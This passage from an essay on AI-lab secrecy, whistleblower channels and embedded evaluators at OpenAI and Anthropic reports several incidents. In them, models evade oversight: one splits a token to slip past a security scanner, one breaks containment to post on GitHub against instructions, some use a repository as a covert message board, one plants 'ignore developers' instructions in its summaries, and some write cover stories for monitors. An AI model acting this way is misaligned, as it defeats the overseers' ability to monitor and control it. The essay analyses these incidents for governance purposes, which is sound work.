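The researchers wrote that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen even if everyone at the company wanted to prevent accidents.

Suppose an employee's warning has a 1% chance of preventing a $100 million accident, so on average it is worth $1 million. Being fired would cost the employee $500,000 in pay and stock. Anyone who counted everybody's interests equally would want the employee to send the warning, even if dismissal were certain. But if 10,000 people share the benefit equally, the employee's part is only $100. A purely self-interested employee would keep quiet whenever the chance of dismissal was above 1 in 5,000.

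People who work on safety usually care about more than their own share. If this employee would give up $25,000 to get the warning heard, they would accept up to a 5% chance of dismissal.

Employees reach that 5% risk quickly when a rule is vague. For example, a company might score every message's sensitivity from 0 to 100 and fire anyone who sends one above 60. If employees know this, they can safely send everything up to 60. If they know only that the limit is between 40 and 80, and every value seems equally likely, a message that scores 42 carries a 5% risk, so they will send nothing more sensitive. The table assumes that permitted messages are spread evenly between 0 and 60.

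| Where staff think the limit is | Highest score they will send | Permitted messages they hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Between 50 and 70 | 51 | 15% |
| Between 40 and 80 | 42 | 30% |
| Between 20 and 100 | 24 | 60% |

The company's real limit is 60 in every row, and staff on average believe it is 60. Staff hold back more in some rows because they are less certain where the limit is.

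An unexplained dismissal can have this effect even if the rules don't change. Employees who had put the limit between 50 and 70 may decide it could be almost anywhere. If the company explained which rule the person had broken, it could impose the same punishment and lose far fewer warnings.

The calculation may understate the damage because it treats all permitted messages as equally useful. A specific warning is usually more useful than a general one, but also more sensitive. On the other hand, real employees can ask a manager where the limit is, which takes little effort if the manager answers quickly and in writing, and some people will speak whatever the penalty. The public hears mostly about those people, so famous cases are a poor guide to how an average employee behaves.

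It is uncertain whether the dismissals have silenced anyone at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues give no figures, and they could no longer observe the company from inside when they wrote. Wang summarized the message to remaining staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". People who have lost their jobs have a reason to describe the effects as harmful, though they also know their colleagues well. OpenAI could find out more by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether people get punished for delivering bad news, as DORA's surveys do, and comparing the answers with any earlier ones.

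### A memo to the board

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher who later argued for much tighter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights and methods. He said he showed it to some colleagues and managers, then sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident.

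He said the company then gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He also said that when it dismissed him in April 2024, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of a leak. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

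*OpenAI #8*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews other complaints that Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had made about him. These included that he had spoken to a think tank and had told a friend in a private message that he expected such AI to become a government project. Aschenbrenner said that these conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. Mowshowitz concludes that the investigators set out to find an offense and found none, but he relies on Aschenbrenner's description of the evidence.

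OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner is right about the memo, that part of the case is the more troubling one, because the memo never left the company. A board is supposed to oversee the executives, which is hard if employees need the executives' permission to write to it. The memo was also about protecting secrets, so OpenAI had a security reason to want its board to read it.

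The document Aschenbrenner sent to outsiders is a harder case. He decided for himself what was sensitive, and people are bad at judging which details a rival could combine with others. A company can reasonably require a second person to check, but that is a reason to have a quick review procedure. If staff had long shared drafts without one, an employee could easily assume that sharing was allowed. Balesni describes taking similar care two years later, but he also kept his managers informed.

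### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A company can't threaten to fire people who have already left, and they may know a great deal. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had another way to keep them quiet. It asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and never to reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than a year's salary.

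Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who worries about AI companies building very capable systems in secret, refused to sign when he left. He expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. But Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises.

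The fact that OpenAI had never carried out the threat is a weak defense, because a company never has to act on a threat that frightens everyone into signing. In the calculation above, the expected loss deters employees, so one who expects to lose $2 million will accept a much smaller risk than one who expects to lose $500,000.

Agreements of this kind can also discourage people from reporting concerns to the government. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

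On June 4, 2024, between those two disputes, 13 people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had formerly worked there, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signers argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks of AI involve nothing illegal.

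They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned shares because of it.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to bring concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organization.
- Companies would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protected trade secrets.
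- Companies would not punish staff who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

The first three are compatible with quite strict secrecy because they let a company protect its secrets. California law now requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, which covers part of the second. The fourth is the most contentious because the person with the grievance would decide when the other routes had failed. A lab could reasonably fear that someone would publish a dangerous or valuable method after losing an argument. The signers tried to address this by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company that built such a process would therefore rarely face such disclosures.

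Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The complaint is fair, since readers can't check a general accusation and managers can't act on it. But the agreements covered such details, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the signers had nothing specific to report or were following the rules they objected to.

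### What anonymous sources can show

Employees were still talking to journalists seven weeks after the 2026 dismissals became public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates about the unreleased models. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

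One reading is that debate inside the two companies is healthy. Employees evidently discuss with each other whether to stop training models, a very unwelcome suggestion at an AI company. Senior people have also expressed similar fears under their own names. Executives must be aware of these fears, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", a warning the company's alignment lead publicly quoted in September.

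Staff may instead have gone to Axios because nobody inside was listening. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first. Employees who expect a fair hearing from a manager have less reason to risk calling a reporter.

The number of sources can't settle the matter. Two dozen people are a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies, and a reporter who looks for worried employees will find some at almost any large firm. Some sources may have heard about the debates from outside. It would be more useful to know whether the sources had first raised their concerns internally, and what answer they got.

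The companies' replies suggest that their leaders had heard the general warning and that the disagreement was over how to respond. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Sandia's engineers had a similar problem, since the officials who read their warnings had other priorities.

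But general fears are the easiest warnings to pass on, because they reveal almost nothing a rival could use. The sources told Mills that some advanced models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. To work on that problem, an engineer would need to know which model did this, after what training and in which tests, and those details are likely to be secret. Employees can therefore argue openly about whether AI is dangerous without seeing the specific findings that would help them make it safer.

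Unclear rules about contacting evaluators may make this worse. An investigator can trace an email to METR more easily than a conversation with a journalist who protects sources, because the email carries the sender's name. If employees think either could get them fired, some of those who decide to speak will choose the journalist, who has no contract with the company and may publish what they say.

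## Internal rules that carry warnings between compartments

AI companies have started to add channels for internal warnings to their policies. People in closed projects need these channels most, because the team that could use their warning may not be allowed to know about the project.

In a hypothetical case, Maya works on a closed project that makes a model cheaper to run by training it to write its working notes in shorthand. Another team owns a monitor that reads those notes for signs of cheating. Maya tries the monitor on 200 sessions in which she told the model to cheat. It catches 120, compared with 180 for the previous model. Staff will start using the new model in three weeks, and nobody on the monitoring team has access to her project.

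In a generative culture, Maya would simply tell the monitoring team. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, but its examples of misconduct include "mishandling restricted data" and unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels". If Maya worked under that policy and her project forbade her to discuss it with anyone outside the project, she couldn't be sure whether talking to the monitoring team was good practice or misconduct. She might therefore look for an official route.

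### Reviewers who can see both sides

Warnings can travel between compartments through a group of reviewers with access to many projects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such group, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. Before a release, staff send it a report on what the model can do and, if the model may be dangerous, another on the safeguards. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or the chief executive's appointee decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 gave a similar job to internal councils.

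A reviewer who knew about both the shorthand and the monitor would see the problem at once. But Maya's finding could easily fail to reach the group. The framework applies mainly to models that might reach a new level of dangerous capability, and hers is cheaper but no more capable. Even if the group reviewed the model, OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. The report could therefore list the monitor with its old 90% success rate, and the reviewers would have no reason to doubt it. The company could fix this by stating, next to each safeguard, which model staff last tested it on.

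A later proposal, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), would help more. It would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Maya's project would then have to show that the monitor worked on its own model during training, when the method is still fairly easy to change.

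The advisory group is less able to stop something the company's leaders want. The leaders appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework has no rule about recording dissent, whereas managers at Naval Reactors had to seek dissent out.

### Findings that staff can read

OpenAI's employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, "subject to certain limits for highly sensitive information". The framework doesn't specify who sets those limits. If the head of a closed project sets them, the exception could cover exactly the results that other teams need.

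The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to sharing summaries with ordinary staff without waiting for a request, after removing highly sensitive information. A smaller group of staff would get a nearly complete version so that they could point out technical problems. Anthropic has since revised the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document explaining how the company meets Californian and European rules, has no clause on staff access to findings, but OpenAI still uses its older framework alongside it.

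Even if Maya never sent her warning, a summary could lead someone else to notice the problem. A member of the monitoring team who read that the monitor catches 90% of cheating by the new model would know that nobody on the team had tested it on that model. But someone has to read the summary first. Suppose 30 people know enough to notice the mistake, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it if they read the summary. If they have to request it and only 5% do, the chance that anyone notices is about 26%. If the company sends it to all of them and 40% read it, the chance is about 92%. These figures are invented, and treating the readers as independent makes both chances too high, but the company can get most of the improvement by emailing the summary.

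The summary also has to arrive in time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, proposes that companies document a model's abilities, test results and safety measures before their own staff start using it, and share that record with government agencies and "cleared internal staff". Maya's warning would get through only if the cleared staff included the owners of every safeguard the model depends on.

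### Anonymous reports and the duty to reply

If Maya fears her manager's reaction, she can report anonymously. At OpenAI she would use the Integrity Line, which the company opened in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). The compliance team receives the report and consults subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or refer the report to senior leaders, the advisory group or the board's safety committee.

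The warning gets through if the compliance team thinks to ask the people who own the monitor. But the people who know the most about the shorthand are on Maya's project, and one of them may be the manager she was worried about. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, praised OpenAI for giving the compliance team a central role, but found it unclear whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI shares reports only on a "strict need-to-know basis", which protects the person reporting but can keep the warning from the team that has to act on it.

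Anonymity is also weaker in a small compartment, because a report's contents can reveal who wrote it. OpenAI says it can't identify a reporter from the line's metadata. But if Maya's project has eight members and only two have run the monitor on the new notes, the contents of a report about them would narrow the search to those two.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. If someone raises a safety concern anonymously, OpenAI promises only to tell them when the review has ended. It explains that these concerns often involve good-faith disagreement, so not everyone will be satisfied with the result. That is a fair reason not to promise agreement, but OpenAI could still set a deadline.

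California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is stricter about replies. A large developer must give anyone who reports through its anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. But the channel is for staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and for reports of catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Maya trains models, so she may not qualify, and a weaker monitor may not count as a catastrophic danger on its own. Even if the law covered her report, a monthly update could arrive a week after staff had started using the model.

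In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an automated security alert is false, they halt the process that set it off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A lab couldn't halt a project half an hour after every employee's complaint, but it could require the project's leaders to answer a specific warning about a safeguard in writing before going ahead.

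The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, focuses on whether staff use such channels. Under one of its measures, companies should promote a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists are that staff can challenge decisions about serious risks, that they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company acts on the reports it receives. These signs resemble the statements in DORA's surveys, and a company could check most of them with little effort. OpenAI's policy doesn't include figures on how many safety concerns staff have raised or how many changed a decision, so outsiders can't judge how well its channel works.

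### Notices that leave out the secret

Maya's quickest route would be to tell the monitoring team, in a short notice, that the next model writes some of its notes in shorthand, that the monitor caught 120 of 200 known cheats instead of 180, and that they should retest the monitor before staff start using the model. The notice would leave out how the training produces the shorthand and how much money it saves. It would still reveal that the company uses shorthand, but the monitoring team will see that anyway when the model arrives.

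OpenAI introduced a procedure for notices of this kind in September 2026, though its notices go to the public. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag suspected model misbehavior for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within 12 if they need a minor one. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders.

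The first six notices show how much a company can disclose without explaining its methods. In one incident, models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate. In another, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. A monitoring team in any compartment, or at any other lab, could look for the same behavior without knowing how OpenAI had trained the models.

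The deadlines matter less if nobody notices an incident for months. The earliest of the six happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the earliest incident went unnoticed for more than four months.

Maya's warning might not qualify for this procedure, because the fault was in the monitor and her model cheated only when she told it to. OpenAI also has an internal plan for safety incidents, which an employee's report can trigger. Staff assess the incident's severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". This would work if whoever chose the teams knew that the monitor depended on readable notes. The company investigates the cause of each incident, but holds a retrospective to record the lessons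 only "if needed". It could therefore repair the monitor without asking which other safeguards depend on people being able to read the notes.

A lab could avoid these problems by publishing an internal list of safeguards with an owner for each, and letting anyone write to an owner directly. Another member of Maya's project could check her notice for secrets the same day. Her manager would receive a copy but couldn't block the notice.

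### A right to ask, and to appeal

Once the monitoring team has Maya's notice, it needs samples of the shorthand to retrain the monitor. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, access to systems and data depends on a person's job and need to know, and the company regularly reviews who has access. The framework doesn't describe a way to appeal a refusal.

A lab could add a rule for requesting samples without opening the project to everyone. The monitoring team would ask for 500 samples and explain why. Maya's manager would have two working days to agree or to refuse in writing. The team could then appeal to someone who has access to the project but doesn't work for the manager. That person would have three more days to decide. Even if the manager refused and the team won its appeal, it would have the samples a week after asking, with about two weeks left to retrain the monitor before staff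 use the model.

The manager may have good reason to refuse, because a skilled reader could work out the method from 500 samples. The person hearing the appeal could let two members of the monitoring team study the notes inside the project's system, or have Maya's colleagues test each new version of the monitor and report the score. The second option protects the method better but slows the work, since the team can't see which notes the monitor got wrong.

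Without Maya's notice, the monitoring team wouldn't have known there was anything to ask for. A directory listing a contact person and a one-line description for each closed project would help a little, but hardly anyone would guess from it that a cost-cutting project had damaged a monitor.

Written refusals also let the company compare managers. A manager who refuses nine requests in ten, when others refuse two, should have to explain why. But a spy could use the full record to learn which projects the company guards most closely, so only a few people should be able to read all of it. Security staff would also need to know that these requests are normal. Otherwise an engineer who asks the staff of three closed projects about the same fault could seem to be collecting secrets.

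### What OpenAI found by using its own model

These rules can carry a warning only after somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited use under monitoring, and this use exposed behavior that the company's earlier tests had missed.

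In one session, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. It openly wrote that it did this to get around the scanner. Each step could seem harmless if a safeguard checked only one action at a time.

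OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the company's safeguards for internal use.

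This is good evidence that supervised use of a model reveals failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence for giving more people access. OpenAI doesn't give the number of users or compare a small group with a large one, and it credits the limits and the monitoring as well as the use. If a failure happens once in 1,000 sessions, there is an 18% chance of seeing it in 200 test sessions and a 99% chance in 5,000 sessions of ordinary use. A dozen busy engineers could run those 5,000 sessions. More users help mainly by bringing different tasks and by including someone who recognizes a fault that the monitor doesn't flag.

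One of OpenAI's main examples came from an internal evaluation rather than everyday work. The model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the software meant to contain it, then posted its entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen its new training technique and used it in their own entries. The model had leaked a small algorithmic secret without any employee breaking a rule.

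Incidents like this are a reason to limit what an unreleased model can reach. Stix and colleagues would also limit which employees can use it, based on what their work requires and perhaps their security clearance. Fewer people might then notice a fault. A lab could partly make up for this by letting some staff who aren't allowed to run the model read records of its sessions, with secret methods removed.

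## Independent evaluators working inside the company

A company that restricts information internally can still give a few outsiders broad access. These embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's, study its secret evidence, and publish conclusions about its models without revealing the secrets. This lets more people scrutinize the company while its rivals learn little.

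Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might want independent evaluators working inside it. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the evidence behind them would help malicious actors if published, and other evidence, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff use it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which evaluators can't learn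 by testing the model alone. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

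*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, but METR may comment publicly on what it had to remove.

Anthropic had more control over METR's earlier work. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it wrote a summary for Anthropic's system card. According to METR (2026), Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

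METR could still be critical under such arrangements. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. An evaluator can find mistakes like these in the documents a company sends, but may never learn what the documents leave out.

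### The first large assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build their successors may have less and less time to find problems in each new model.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

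METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
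| The same index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

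On the same day, METR published a second document, which shows more clearly what an outsider can gain from access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

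The figure of 1.97 is less than two, but many readers of the public version would have imagined a lower one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have found it much harder to raise that doubt.

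### What readers must take on trust

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms gave it. METR had begun the work two months before those terms, which may explain the difference.

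METR responded with a table listing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Together with notes elsewhere in the report, the table covers every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Such a table can show readers which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. In an invented example, METR might write that records of staff experiments raised its estimate, but that it can't give the figures. Readers would then know what kind of evidence was missing and that it raised the estimate, but couldn't check its strength. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

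Readers must therefore trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of evidence and that METR interpreted it well. Relying on METR's interpretation requires a lot of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Suppose that public evidence suggests a 40% chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and an evaluator who has seen all the evidence puts the chance at 70%. If readers would stay at 40% when the evaluator is wrong, a reader who is 80% sure that the evaluator read the evidence correctly should estimate 64%, and a reader who is only 30% sure should estimate 49%. Unless they can see the evidence themselves, the two readers can argue only about how far to trust the evaluator, not about what the evidence means.

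Like evaluators working inside an AI company, financial auditors ask the public to trust work it can't see, but auditors check accounts against settled rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra points out that research on whether AI might escape human control has no such rules. According to Cotra, companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine its overseers. An evaluator's judgment may be the best available, but other researchers can't improve on it or turn it into a standard unless they can see the reasons for it.

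On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic replied on December 4 and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

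The Drell panel, which reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons in 1990, worked for a congressional committee that could handle classified evidence. Anthropic has no comparable arrangement with the British committee, and a leak could help its rivals. But Anthropic could let one or two experts chosen by the committee read the redacted passages in its offices, without taking copies, and report whether METR's conclusions follow. The public would then have a second opinion on the hidden evidence, though one or two more people would know what it contains.

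Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish a worrying conclusion. If it had wanted only to protect its reputation, it would have had more reason to fight over the conclusion than over the evidence. This doesn't show that every redaction was necessary, since a company can have good reasons for most of its cuts and still make one just to avoid embarrassment.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

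On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms at length. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and copies of models saved during training.

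| Evaluator | What it examines | An important condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | No published results about models that only staff can use |
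| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The inner workings of models in training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the evaluators' access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

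The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception only in an unreleased model, it can't tell the public, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The people with authority over the company will therefore know more than its customers do, which is appropriate if the committee acts on the findings.

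Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Stricter rules apply to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an engineer may be wrong about a project or repeat a rumor. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns which remarks the evaluators took seriously.

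OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo can speak freely. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages.

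A few evaluators at a large company depend on employees coming to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a fault in a safeguard. If evaluators interview 15 employees at random, they have only a 14% chance of meeting one of the 30. If anyone may approach the evaluators privately, and each of the 30 has a 10% chance of doing so, the evaluators have a 96% chance of hearing about the fault. If employees know the company will find out, and each one's chance of coming forward falls to 1%, the evaluators' chance of hearing about it falls to 26%.

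OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. That helps when evaluators know whom to ask for, but they may never have heard of the most useful person.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". Judging by the published terms, both are right, though OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

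### The comparison with bank examiners

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. In the United States, government examiners have long worked full-time inside the largest banks. Like METR's team, they see secrets that would be valuable to competitors.

METR has only the powers that Anthropic has agreed to give it, while bank examiners get theirs from the law. Examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it and remove its managers. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the examinations.

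American law also makes it safer for a bank to be candid with its federal regulator. Lawyers' advice is normally confidential, but a company that shows it to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it in court. A bank can show such advice to its federal regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. An AI company has no such protection when it shows its evaluators an awkward legal memo, so its lawyers may advise against sharing one.

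The public learns much less from a bank examiner than from METR. Examination reports are secret, and a bank that publishes its own without permission breaks the law. Examiners can manage without publicity because they can force a bank to act. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, so its influence comes mainly from readers who apply pressure. Redactions weaken that influence by giving readers less information.

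Legal powers don't guarantee results either. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they examine. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request, and one employee reported seeing the "capture set in" within three weeks.

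### Gyges's objections, and a reply

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejects the comparison with banks altogether. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers "No" and gives four reasons.

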